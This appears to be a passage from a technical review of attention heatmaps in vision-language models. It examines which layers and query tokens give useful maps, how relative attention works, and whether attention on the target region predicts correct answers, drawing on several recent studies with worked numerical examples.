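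The best layers differ between model families. LLaVA's are near the middle, Qwen's are closer to the output, and in Gemma a good layer recurs every few layers. Liu and colleagues suspect that design choices or training strategies cause these differences, but they leave the question open. They found that the pattern within a model was stable across four datasets, so a researcher would need to profile each model only once.

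That conclusion may be too broad. The questions in all four datasets require the model to find and read text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts or infographics. The results don't show whether the same layers would be best for finding a dog or comparing the positions of two cups. Wu and colleagues cite *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), by Shi, Yu and Yang, for the claim that attention depends on the task as well as the layer. If that is right, a profile made on receipts may not apply to street scenes.

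### Why the peaks scatter when the profile is stable

A layer can have the best average on every dataset and still seldom be the peak, like layer B, so scattered peaks and a stable profile can both be real. Both groups studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B with annotations from the same collection, so we can compare their methods on that model. The most common peak in Wu and colleagues' count is layer 20, which falls within the range of the layers that Liu and colleagues selected (18, 22 and 24) but is not one of them. Researchers differ in whether they number layers from 0 or 1, but that shifts a layer by only one place, too little to explain the difference.

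Part of the explanation may be that the concentration score depends on how much attention the target receives, while AUROC depends only on the order of the patches. In the street photograph, two of the 16 image tokens are on the sign. Suppose one layer gives each sign patch 0.007 and every other patch 0.006. Its AUROC is 100%, because both sign patches outrank all the others, but its concentration score is only 1.14. A second layer gives the two sign patches 0.040 and 0.001, and every other patch 0.002. Its AUROC is 50%, no better than chance, but its concentration score is 4.75. Profiling would select the first layer, even though the second would be the peak layer.

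A sink outside the target can also lower the concentration score a great deal, because it raises the average over the image. It has little effect on the AUROC, because even if it outranks the target, it is only one patch out of hundreds.

The layer that concentrates most on the target may also depend on which words go into the average, since words in a question can refer to different parts of the picture. Wu and colleagues average over many text tokens, while Liu and colleagues use a single position.

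The peak layer may also vary in some cases because the picture contains more than one relevant object. *Blink* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided the image into a grid of regions and tracked which region the last text token attended to most in each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. When an image contained several important objects, such as a building and people, the most attended region moved from one object to another between layers. If the annotators marked only the people, the peak layer would be one that attends to the people, and a layer that attends to the building would look like a failure even if the model used both objects.

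In the examples that Feng and colleagues plotted, the most attended region was usually the correct one in layers 12 to 26, and it also received a larger share of the attention on the image than in other layers. This is weaker evidence than a count over a dataset, but it suggests that the useful layers of this model span a wide range.

### What the model does at each depth

Papers that appear to disagree about layers sometimes differ only in their terms. Feng and colleagues call layers 12 to 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B "middle" layers, while Liu and colleagues call layers 16 to 26 of the same model "deep". These ranges cover 38–81% and 50–81% of the model's depth, so the two findings largely coincide.

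Attention maps alone can't establish which of these layers matter to the answer. To find out, researchers remove access to the image at different depths and observe what the model can still do. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B, a much larger model than most in this literature, to describe 80 photographs. They then blocked attention to the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards. A language model listed the objects in the descriptions produced with and without the blocking, and the researchers compared the lists using an F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented objects.

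Blocking access to the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed the descriptions. The F1 score was about 0.8, close to the practical maximum because the judging model sometimes matches objects inconsistently. The score changed most as the starting layer for the blocking moved between layers 20 and 40, which are at about 25–50% of the depth of this roughly 80-layer model. When Kaduri and colleagues allowed access to the image only in middle layers, about a quarter of the total, performance fell only slightly.

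Their experiments also show that a map can miss a path by which the image affects the answer. When they blocked the generated words from attending to the image in every layer but let the prompt's words attend to it, the model still described the main objects, with an F1 score of 0.4. When they instead blocked the prompt's words from attending to the image, the score was 0. The prompt, "describe the image", had evidently taken up a summary of the image. A generated word can therefore get visual information by attending to the prompt, which a heatmap over the image will not show.

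In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, setting the vectors of the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Accuracy almost collapsed when they did this at certain early layers, but stayed close to normal beyond layers 18 to 20. They take this to mean that the model has by then moved what it needs from the image into the text tokens.

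They also made Qwen2.5-VL answer from the vectors of intermediate layers. Accuracy was almost zero before layer 18 and rose afterwards. This fits the masking results, but it can't show that the answer was absent earlier, because the model's final step was trained to turn the last layer's vectors into words. An earlier layer might contain the answer in a form that this step can't convert.

In four of the models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, zeroing the image tokens lowered accuracy again at a late layer, such as layer 29 of 32. Song and colleagues call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at the picture before answering. They saw nothing similar in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL.

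The comparison with a second glance is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. If the zeros remove the image from all later layers, zeroing at layer 25 should do at least as much harm as zeroing at layer 29, because it would also prevent the second glance. A drop at layer 29 alone makes sense if each test masks only one layer. Otherwise, the zeros may disrupt a computation that is sensitive to unusual vectors. The late drop is a reason to examine layer 29, but it doesn't prove that the model extracts new evidence there.

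Converted to shares of depth, the accounts look like this:

| Source | Model | What happens | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Most visual information reaches the text | 20–40 of about 80 | 25–50% |
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Masking the most attended patches lowers accuracy | 9–15 of 32 | 28–47% |
| Feng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | The most attended region is usually correct | 12–26 of 32 | 38–81% |
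| Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Zeroing the image tokens stops mattering much | 18–20 of 32 | 56–63% |
| Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Zeroing them matters again | 29 of 32 | 91% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | The most common peak layer | 22 of 36 | 61% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The most common peak layer | 20 of 28 | 71% |

The accounts of the early layers differ more. Kaduri and colleagues find that in InternVL2-76B, the image receives a large share of the attention in roughly the first five layers, then much less, and somewhat more again between layers 20 and 40. Liu and colleagues report that early layers attend mostly to text and later layers attend gradually more to the image. One reason for the difference is that Kaduri and colleagues add up the attention to all image tokens, while Liu and colleagues average it per token. If an input has 576 image tokens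 and 60 text tokens, and each group receives half the attention, the image's total share is high, but each text token gets on average nearly ten times as much attention as each image token. The studies also use different models and tasks, so the difference in measurement may not explain the whole discrepancy.

Neither measure shows whether the attention goes to the right place. Song and colleagues marked the relevant region and the distracting bright regions by hand in 1,000 TextVQA examples. Across the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, attention to the relevant region rose gradually with depth, while attention to the distracting regions was high throughout. A later layer can therefore be better than an earlier one and still be noisy.

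The layers that locate the evidence best are not always those where the model depends most on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the two largely overlap, since the profiled layers are 14 to 19 and zeroing the image matters until about layers 18 to 20. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three profiled layers, 22 and 24, come after zeroing the image stops mattering, assuming Song and colleagues used the same 28-layer version. A map from layer 24 may mark the right text on a receipt even though the model has already extracted the information it uses to answer. Such a map is still useful for localisation, but it is weaker evidence of what the answer depended on.

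### Averaging over layers

A researcher who doesn't know which layer to choose can average them all, as Cao and colleagues did. Averaging worked better than any of the 16 single heads they tested, four from each of four layers. The choice of head mattered more than the choice of layer. The average recovery rate for each layer's heads was between 16.2% and 20.7% of the annotated objects, but within layer 25 one head recovered 5.9% and another 34.3%.

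However, they did not test a single layer averaged over all its heads, which is what Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use, so their result is not evidence that the average of all layers beats one good layer. Liu and colleagues come closer to that comparison, though they average a few selected layers rather than use one. The table gives AUROC averaged over their four datasets. For the last-layer figures, they added some noise removal and smoothing to an earlier method that reads only the final layer.

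| Model | Last layer | Average of all layers | Average of profiled layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 70.8 | 75.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA 13B | 72.1 | 76.3 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.2 | 68.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 65.7 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.2 | 59.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.2 | 61.8 | 81.2 |

In every model, the profiled layers scored 8 to 22 points higher than the average of all layers. The profiling examples came from TextVQA, but the advantage also held on the other datasets. On receipts, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.4 with the profiled layers and 62.3 with all layers. The last layer of Gemma-3-4B was barely better than chance, so its heatmap would be almost useless for locating the evidence. The last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which *Vision Language Models are Biased* used for its main maps, was considerably better but still 10 points below the profiled layers.

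Improving the map had a smaller effect on the answers. Liu and colleagues use their maps to darken the less attended parts of an image before the model answers. When they left out the profiling step, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 73.4% to 71.0%.

The two studies also differ in how they score a map. Cao and colleagues use only the brightest point of each map, so a map can do well on their test if one patch on the object stands out. AUROC is computed over every patch inside and outside the target, so a map with one bright patch on a long line of text scores poorly. Cao and colleagues also wanted a method that needs no annotated regions. Without annotations, a researcher can't profile layers this way, and an average is safer than an arbitrary head.

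Averaging raw weights gives the most influence to the layers that attend most to the image, which may not be the ones that locate the evidence. Suppose an early layer puts 0.40 of its attention on the street photograph, spread evenly over the 16 patches, and a middle layer puts only 0.05 on it, including 0.02 on the sign's two patches. Their concentration scores are 1.0 and 3.2, respectively. The average of the raw weights scores 1.24, because the early layer supplies most of the weight. If each layer's map is first rescaled to sum to 1, the average scores 2.1. Two papers that both report an "average over layers" may therefore show quite different maps if only one of them rescales first.

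### Choosing a layer after seeing the maps

Researchers sometimes look through all the layers and show the one whose map makes the most sense. This can make almost any region look important. Suppose each of 36 layers had a 5% chance of putting its brightest patch on some irrelevant object. If the layers were independent, the probability that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or about 84%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Choosing the layer in advance, using other annotated examples of the same kind of question, avoids this problem. It also makes the maps of different images comparable, because they all come from the same layer.

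## How much does the map depend on the text used to extract it?

After fixing the layer, a researcher still has to choose the text. For the street photograph and the question "What is the name of this street?", they could read the attention from the question's words or from the position where the answer begins, and would get different maps from the same run of the model. Rewording the question changes the run, because the model then processes different tokens. The text the model has already written also affects the map. After "The sign on the left says", the next word's attention may go to the sign partly because "sign" and "left" are now in the text. Papers tend to call all three effects query sensitivity, but each needs a different test.

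### Reading the question, a cue or the generated text

Wu and colleagues compared two query texts on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in high-resolution images. They used the question itself and a short visual cue, written by GPT-5, that describes what to look at. In most layers, the average concentration score on the target region was higher for the cue than for the question.

Their explanation is that a question contains words that refer to no particular region, and averaging over them dilutes the map. Suppose a question has ten tokens, each with the same total attention on the image. Two of them refer to the street sign and have a concentration score of 5, while the other eight have a score of 1. The averaged map scores 1.8. A cue made only of two tokens like those for the sign would score 5, even though the model attends to the sign no better. Word order adds to the problem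 because the early words of a question can't attend to the later ones in a causal model, so "street" can't affect the maps for "What is the name of this".

However, GPT-5 had seen the image when it wrote the cues, so a cue could contain information that the question lacked. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 write cues for their training data, they let it include positions, as in "The stuffed animal on the left". If the question mentions only a toy, this cue adds the kind of toy and its position, which leaves the model less to find. A fairer test of short cues would use a writer who had read the question but not seen the image.

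Wu and colleagues' second comparison doesn't have this problem, because they fine-tuned a model to write its own cue. A separate detector turns its attention heatmap into a box, and the original model then answers from the full image and an enlarged crop of the box. They changed only the tokens whose attention formed the heatmap. The table gives accuracy on V\*, with the original model's accuracy without a crop in the last row.

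| Query text | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 92.1 | 86.9 |
| Question | 89.0 | 85.9 |
| All generated text | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| No crop | 84.3 | 76.4 |

The cue also had an advantage here, because Wu and colleagues had rewarded the model during training for concentrating the attention of the cue's tokens on the target, and the detector had learned only from cue heatmaps. Given this, extracting the map with the question worked surprisingly well. V\* has only a few hundred questions, so the 1.0-point gap on Qwen2.5-VL-7B amounts to two or three questions.

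Averaging attention over all the generated text did much worse than either, and on Qwen3-VL-8B it cancelled the whole benefit of cropping. The generated text includes the cue, so the average contained the useful attention along with attention from many other tokens. This fits the explanation that the other tokens dilute the useful attention, although the detector's unfamiliarity with such heatmaps may account for some of the loss.

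*ClueTracer* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in models that reason at length before answering. In its worked example, attention from the question to the image is weak, while attention from the generated text also falls on distracting objects because the reasoning has drifted. ClueTracer therefore looks for the generated tokens relevant to the question and uses their attention. One example isn't enough to tell how common this problem is.

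Zhang and colleagues take the map from a single position, the start of the answer, so they don't have to average over words. At that point the model has processed the whole question but hasn't written anything. They compare this map with a second one because some patches are bright for any text.

### Relative attention

The second map comes from the same image and position, with the generic instruction to describe the image in place of the question. If $A(x,q)$ is the attention map for image $x$ and question $q$, and $q'$ is the generic instruction, then relative attention is

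$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

with the division done separately for each patch. Suppose one patch of the street photograph is a visual attention sink in the sky, and another lies on the sign:

| Patch | Attention for the question | Attention for the generic instruction | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Sign | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 |

In the raw map, the sky is almost seven times as bright as the sign, but after the division, the sign is three times as bright as the sky. Other researchers use the same formula and instruction in *MVI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of misleading images.

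Relative attention measures how much the question changes the attention to a patch, rather than how much attention the patch gets. Suppose a dog fills most of a photograph and the question is "What breed is this?" A general description would also have to mention the dog, so a patch on its face might get 0.030 with either prompt. The patch's relative attention would then be 1, the same as the sink's, even if the model's answer depended on that patch.

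Very dark patches cause the opposite problem. A patch of pavement whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 has a relative attention of 5, so it appears brighter than the sign, although it receives only a twelfth as much attention.

The result also depends on the reference text. If the reference instruction had been "Read out any text in the image", the sign would probably have been bright in both maps, and the division would have removed it. A relative attention map therefore shows how attention differs between two requests, and a caption that gives only the question omits the reference text that also shaped the map.

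The method would be useless if attention did not respond to the text. Every patch would then have a relative attention of 1.

### Rewording the same request

One could test whether wording alone changes an attention map by paraphrasing a question, keeping everything else fixed and comparing the maps patch by patch. No published study seems to have done this, though several come close.

*Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite questions from GQA and V\* in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions. It then traced attention from the generated answer back to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using attention rollout corrected for its bias towards early tokens. On GQA, the target box received 19% of the attention for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V\*, the share fell by roughly half. In the yes/no and multiple-choice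 versions, sinks received more attention and the rest was more spread out. The formats produced similar attention in the early layers and began to differ at around layer 12.

The experiment's switch from open-ended to yes/no questions changes both what the model is asked to do and the words at which the rollout starts. Unlike "What colour is the chair?", "Is the chair red?" supplies a possible answer, which the model only has to check, and the rollout starts at "yes" instead of "red". Fan, Luo and colleagues separated the effect of the question's form from that of the instruction added to it, such as "Answer with Yes or No". They found that changing the form caused about three times as much variation in attention as changing the instruction.

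The lower attention could have been harmless, since checking a suggested answer may take less looking. An experiment tested this by increasing the attention inside the target box for the yes/no and multiple-choice versions, using its ratio to the open-ended level to set the increase. Accuracy on V\* rose by 2.0 points for yes/no and 2.9 for multiple choice, and accuracy on GQA rose by about 1.3 points for both. This suggests that the lower attention had caused some wrong answers. But the intervention relies on the annotated box, so it also gives the model a hint about where the evidence is.

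*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) is a benchmark of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays, with paraphrases that keep the clinical meaning. Across nine models, paraphrasing flipped between 3% and 37% of yes/no answers. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", caused the fewest flips (6–8%), while changing "Is there X?" to something like "Is there any sign of X?" caused the most (25–35%).

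Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured the share of attention inside the box for 200 samples in which radiologists had marked the finding. The share was 8.4% where the answer flipped and 14.2% where it did not. They did not compare the maps of two paraphrases, so the result doesn't show that rewording moved the attention. A small or faint finding might receive less attention under any wording and also be harder to judge, which would produce the same difference.

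*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found some evidence of stability. It reworded "What is the main object in the image?" in nine ways and measured how much each head contributed to moving information from the image to the text. With 40 samples for each prompt, the contributions stayed consistent across prompts, so the model apparently uses the same heads for the same task, however it is phrased. This is encouraging for methods that read a few chosen heads, but a head can contribute the same amount while attending to different patches, and identifying the main object is an unusually easy task.

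The order of the image and the question in the prompt also matters. When the image comes first, the question can't affect the image tokens, and *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) confirms that their vectors are identical whichever question follows (a cosine similarity of 1.000). When the question came first, the similarity between the vectors for two different questions fell to 0.825 by the last layer. Yet both questions had changed the same patches by nearly the same amounts, with a spatial correlation of 0.98. A heatmap of where the question changed the image tokens would therefore look almost the same for either question.

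### Attention token by token

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, so each token has its own attention map. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) studies how attention changes over the course of an answer. In the main task, the model receives a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle in text. It has to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using fixed sentences for both, so the researchers know which words need the image.

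Researchers asked four models from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to name the fruit in an image and then solve a text puzzle. At each step of the response, they added up the attention to all image tokens, averaged it over layers and heads, and subtracted the average for all steps and samples. They did the same for the puzzle, the instruction and the words already written. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit and dropped at the puzzle's answer. When they asked for the puzzle first, the peaks changed places. With two questions about one chart, attention to the image rose twice, once for each answer.

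Blocking experiments indicate that these peaks matter. When Gupta and colleagues blocked all information from the image while LLaVA-OneVision-7B was producing the fruit's name, accuracy on the fruit fell from 64.9% to 15.0%, and the model often guessed a common fruit such as banana. When they blocked it during the introductory words, "The fruit in the image is", accuracy rose slightly to 70.9%.

They also tried increasing attention, using a harder task in which a caption contradicts the image about how two objects are placed and the model must report both versions. Increasing attention to the image throughout the answer lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 21.3% to 8.6%. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they increased attention to the image only where the model began to state the spatial relation in the image, and attention to the caption only where it began to state the relation in the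 caption.

Averaging attention over a whole response mixes the few words that need the image with many that don't. However, Gupta and colleagues measured how much attention the image received in total, not which part of it received that attention. Their results can't rule out that a map keeps the same relative distribution over the image while the total rises and falls.

They also found that attention to the image stays high one step after the model produces the fruit's name, when it takes the name as input and chooses the next token. A map made from the answer word's row would include this later attention.

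### Telling a model the wrong action

*Decoupling What from Where* (Chauhan and Ilyasov, 2026) measures where a model's attention goes on phone screens. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B to read an Android screenshot and a goal, then write the coordinates $(x, y)$ of the point to touch. They also told most versions of the model the type of action (click, scroll or type). Some agents generate the action type themselves before the coordinates, but here the researchers supplied it, so they could give the model a wrong one while keeping the screen and the goal the same.

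In the additive variant, the model learns one vector for each action type and adds it to the vector of every text token. Chauhan and Ilyasov measured the share of image attention that fell within 0.10 of the target, where each side of the screen has length 1. They did this on 120 screens, averaging over the heads of a layer three quarters of the way up the model. Evenly spread attention would give a share of 0.026. They also tested two sets of wrong action types. One changed clicks to typing, typing to scrolls and scrolls to clicks, and the other only swapped clicks and scrolls.

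| Position read | Correct type | Wrong type, rotated | Wrong type, clicks and scrolls swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Just before $x$ | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Just before $y$ | 0.111 | 0.064 | 0.049 |

At the position just before $y$, a wrong type roughly halved the attention on the target. At the two earlier positions it made hardly any difference, so the size of the measured effect depends on the choice of token.

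Swapping clicks and scrolls gives better evidence than telling the model to type, because every typing action in the training data had the same target in the corner of the screen, and the model had learned to point there. Attention still fell when clicks and scrolls were swapped. In another variant, which put the action type into a single extra token at the start of the prompt, the share fell only from 0.095 to about 0.08. The attention figures come from one training run of each variant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

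To read the attention just before $y$, Chauhan and Ilyasov fed the model the correct answer instead of letting it write its own, so the text at that position already contained the correct $x$. If the target is at (700, 300), a model that has just read "700" can attend to a vertical strip through the target without having found the target. The map would then look well localised because the researchers had given the model the correct $x$.

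As a check, they repeated the measurement with the model's own answer in the text instead of the correct $x$. The share near the target fell from 0.111 to 0.092 in the additive variant, so most of the localisation did not depend on supplying the correct $x$. The supplied $x$ also cannot explain the difference between correct and wrong types, because it was the same in both.

But even with its own answer, the model has already written $x$ when it attends to the target to write $y$. Just before $x$, the share was only 0.039, so at the measured layer most of the visible localisation comes after the model has written half of the location. The map before $y$ is therefore poor evidence of how the model found the location, though it can show how the model completed it.

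The same problem arises whenever a researcher feeds a model the correct answer and then reads its attention. If the text already contains "the red bus on the left", attention on the bus may show only that the model can match a phrase to an object, not that it would have found the bus by itself.

### When should the map change?

Dependence on the text isn't a defect in itself. Someone who asks for the street's name and then for the colour of a bus should get two different maps, and a map that stayed the same would probably show sinks or prominent objects. What counts against a map is variation that the evidence doesn't call for:

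| Change in the text | Expected effect on the map | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| A question about another object | The bright region moves | Sinks or prominent objects may dominate the map |
| A paraphrase | Little change | The map depends on wording as well as meaning |
| Another word of the same answer | Depends on what the word refers to | An average over the answer may hide the useful map |
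| Polite or filler words added to the question | Little change | The average probably includes too many irrelevant tokens |

If paraphrasing a question changes the attention map, the change is hard to interpret without knowing whether the answer also changed. If it did, the model may have used different parts of the image for each wording. Both maps could then be accurate, and the instability would be in the model. If the answer stayed the same, the model may have obtained the same evidence in a different way, or part of the map may be unrelated to the answer. In either case, one map alone doesn't show how the model handles the question in general.

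Any test of stability also needs to check that the maps for paraphrases agree clearly more than the maps for unrelated questions about the same image. If the correlation is 0.95 for two paraphrases and 0.94 for two unrelated questions, nearly all the agreement between the paraphrases' maps comes from features that the text doesn't affect.

Stability also doesn't prove that a model is using the image. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests on whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer to 9.4% of questions when they were reworded, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But with a blank grey image in place of the X-ray, the larger model kept the same answer 85.0% of the time, and the smaller one 66.4%. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from relying less on the X-ray.

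## Does attention on the right region mean the answer is right?

A VLM can attend strongly to the right part of an image and still give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues studied this using questions about small details. When they asked BLIP-2 what type of bird was in a picture, it answered "white" instead of "egret", and in another picture it read "moma" as "ama". Both answers are close enough to suggest that the model found the bird and the word but couldn't make them out.

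### Small targets

Zhang and colleagues measured how the size of the answer text affects accuracy, using 4,370 TextVQA questions that each have an annotated box around that text. They called the text small if its box covered less than 0.5% of the image and large if it covered at least 5%. They then repeated the test with an enlarged square crop around the box as an extra image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

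| Model | Small, no crop | Small, with crop | Large, no crop | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 | 69.60 | 45.30 | 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

Every model did worse on small targets than on large ones without the crop, but four of the five did better on small targets when given it, so those questions were apparently no harder in themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that target size causes the errors.

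The pixel counts make this plausible. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. In a square image, a target that covers 0.5% of the area has about 564 pixels, enough for a word 47 pixels wide and 12 high, and most small targets have fewer pixels than that.

However, cropping both enlarges the target and shows the model where to look, and in TextVQA a tight crop may contain little apart from the answer. Cropping would therefore also help a model that could read the word but hadn't found it. An improvement after cropping doesn't show whether the model had failed to find the target or failed to see its details.

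### Attention when the answer is wrong

To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues looked at where the models attended. They used relative attention, which divides the map for the question by the map for a generic instruction, and calculated an attention ratio for the annotated box $B$:

$$r(B) = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} A_{\text{rel}}(p)}{\operatorname{mean}_{B'} \sum_{p \in B'} A_{\text{rel}}(p)}$$

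The mean is over all boxes $B'$ of the same size on the image. If the relative attention in the sign's box adds up to 6, and boxes of that size average 2, the ratio is 3.

In the four open models, the average ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers, and attention to the target was similarly strong whether the answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models usually locate the target, so their difficulty with small targets must come from perceiving the detail.

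A ratio above 1 is a weak standard, though. Zhang and colleagues interpret it using Markov's inequality, under which at most $1/r$ of a set of non-negative values can be $r$ or more times the mean. With a ratio of 3, at most a third of the boxes of that size can have as much relative attention as the target. With a ratio of 1.2, up to five sixths can, so the target might not stand out.

The averages also hide differences between examples. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. In 40 of them, the target gets three times as much attention as a typical box, and in the other 60 it gets half as much. The average ratio is 1.5, even though the target got less attention than a typical box in most of the failures. A narrow confidence interval around 1.5 wouldn't reveal this, because it shows how precisely the average is known, not how much the examples vary.

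The evidence therefore suggests that, on average, models do not neglect the target when they answer incorrectly. They may still do so in individual cases, so the evidence does not show that they reliably attend to the right region.

### Seeing but not believing

Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found a similar pattern, which they call "seeing but not believing". They used human annotations to divide each image's tokens into evidence and non-evidence, then compared the attention to the two groups separately for right and wrong answers. In several model families, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence whether the answer was right or wrong.

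The examples show three kinds of error. One model refused to answer although the evidence was in the picture, one answered with something that wasn't there, and one got only part of the answer right. In all three, the attention map averaged over the later half of the layers highlighted the annotated region.

Liu and colleagues suggest that text may dominate the model's decision. Most VLMs combine a large language model with a much smaller vision encoder, and the language model has learned which words tend to occur together. In the invented answer, the model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver" despite the picture, probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

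They also compare the image to a document given to a language model along with a question. Language models often fail to use the necessary facts in such a document, especially when it also contains a lot of irrelevant material. A VLM might similarly make too little use of the evidence available to it.

Both explanations come from earlier research, and Liu and colleagues don't test them separately. One could test the influence of text by removing the image and checking whether the model gives the same wrong answer. Insufficient resolution can't account for every error, because their method improves accuracy by darkening the less attended parts of the image, which adds no detail to the evidence.

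An attention map also cannot establish that a model is "seeing" the evidence, because a model can attend to the patches that contain a blurred word without being able to read it. To show that the model had seen the word, a researcher would need to recover it from the model's internal vectors. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore compatible both with Zhang and colleagues' explanation for small text and with a failure to use evidence that the model has perceived.

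### Does a sharp map predict a right answer?

If attention is similar for right and wrong answers, a heatmap may be a poor way to detect errors. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with sharply focused attention is more likely to be right, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

For each layer, they averaged attention over the heads and the answer's tokens, and rescaled the map to sum to 1. They then measured its sharpness in two ways. The cluster count is the number of separate bright areas after the largest one, so it is 0 for a map with a single focus. The spatial entropy is

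$$H_s = -\sum_p m_p \log m_p$$

where $m_p$ is the share of attention on patch $p$. It is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. (The spatial entropy used to select localisation heads is a different measure, based on clusters.)

Over 3,090 samples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count (95% CI −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the entropy (95% CI −0.047 to 0.024), so any overall linear relationship must be very weak.

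Agreement between repeated answers predicted correctness much better. Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the most common one. This share had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports the same experiment, with the same sample and correlations. The two papers, which appeared a month apart and share most of their authors, therefore count as one result.

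Neither measure of sharpness accounts for where the target is, so a compact bright spot on a sink scores the same as one on the street sign. Some questions also require attention to more than one area. To count three baseball players, a model may need to attend to all three, while "Is this a rainy day?" may depend on the whole scene. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in 22% of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers, mostly for questions about the background.

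One of their examples shows how easily sharp attention can mislead. PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the collar was clearly visible. They describe its attention as sharply focused on the dog, with an entropy of 0.321. By the formula above, attention spread evenly over about 1.4 patches would have the same entropy. A single sink could explain a map this concentrated at least as well as close attention to the dog could.

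Combining different tasks and models can also hide a relationship. The 3,090 samples consist of 1,000 POPE questions, 90 open-ended questions and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Accuracy varies widely between them. Qwen2-VL, for example, got 87.4% of POPE questions right but only 28.8% of the counting questions. Suppose sharp maps are more often right on both an easy task and a hard one, but are much more common on the hard one:

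| | Right answers with sharp maps | Right answers with diffuse maps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Hard task | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Both tasks | 68 of 100 (68%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Sharpness helps to predict the answer within each task, but the correlation over both tasks is zero.

But pooling can't fully explain Mann and colleagues' result. They also tested each model on POPE alone, measuring how often a right answer would rank above a wrong one (AUROC). The sharpness measures scored between 50.1% and 50.5%, which is practically chance, while agreement between samples scored 78% to 81%.

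Other features of attention did contain some information about correctness. In PaliGemma, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of about 0.28), but in the other two models it explained less than 1%. For LLaVA-1.5, Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the complete maps from all 32 layers, which show the position of the attention as well as its sharpness. It predicted correctness on POPE with an AUROC of 72.5%. A similar predictor using a single layer's hidden state reached 95.6%.

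Attention therefore carries some information about whether an answer is reliable. But that information was spread over 18,432 numbers, and a person judging how focused one heatmap is would probably miss it.

### Masking the most attended patches

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary for the model to extract visual features, even though its sharpness doesn't predict success.

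To support that conclusion, they would need to compare these losses with the effect of hiding 30% of the patches at random. Neither paper reports such a control, although both include one when they disable neurons. Suppose random masking had lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by seven points. Then hiding the most attended patches in particular would account for only 1.2 points of its loss.

The masking experiment by Fan, Zhao and colleagues is better evidence because they compared masking the most and least attended patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle layers, and only masking the most attended patches caused a large loss.

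Hiding the patches in Mann and colleagues' experiment also left most answers unaffected, or at least caused few net losses. Accuracy fell by 8 or 11 points, which doesn't show that every correct answer needed those patches. Some may have depended on other parts of the image, and some may have been guesses.

### Evidence that attention on the target helps

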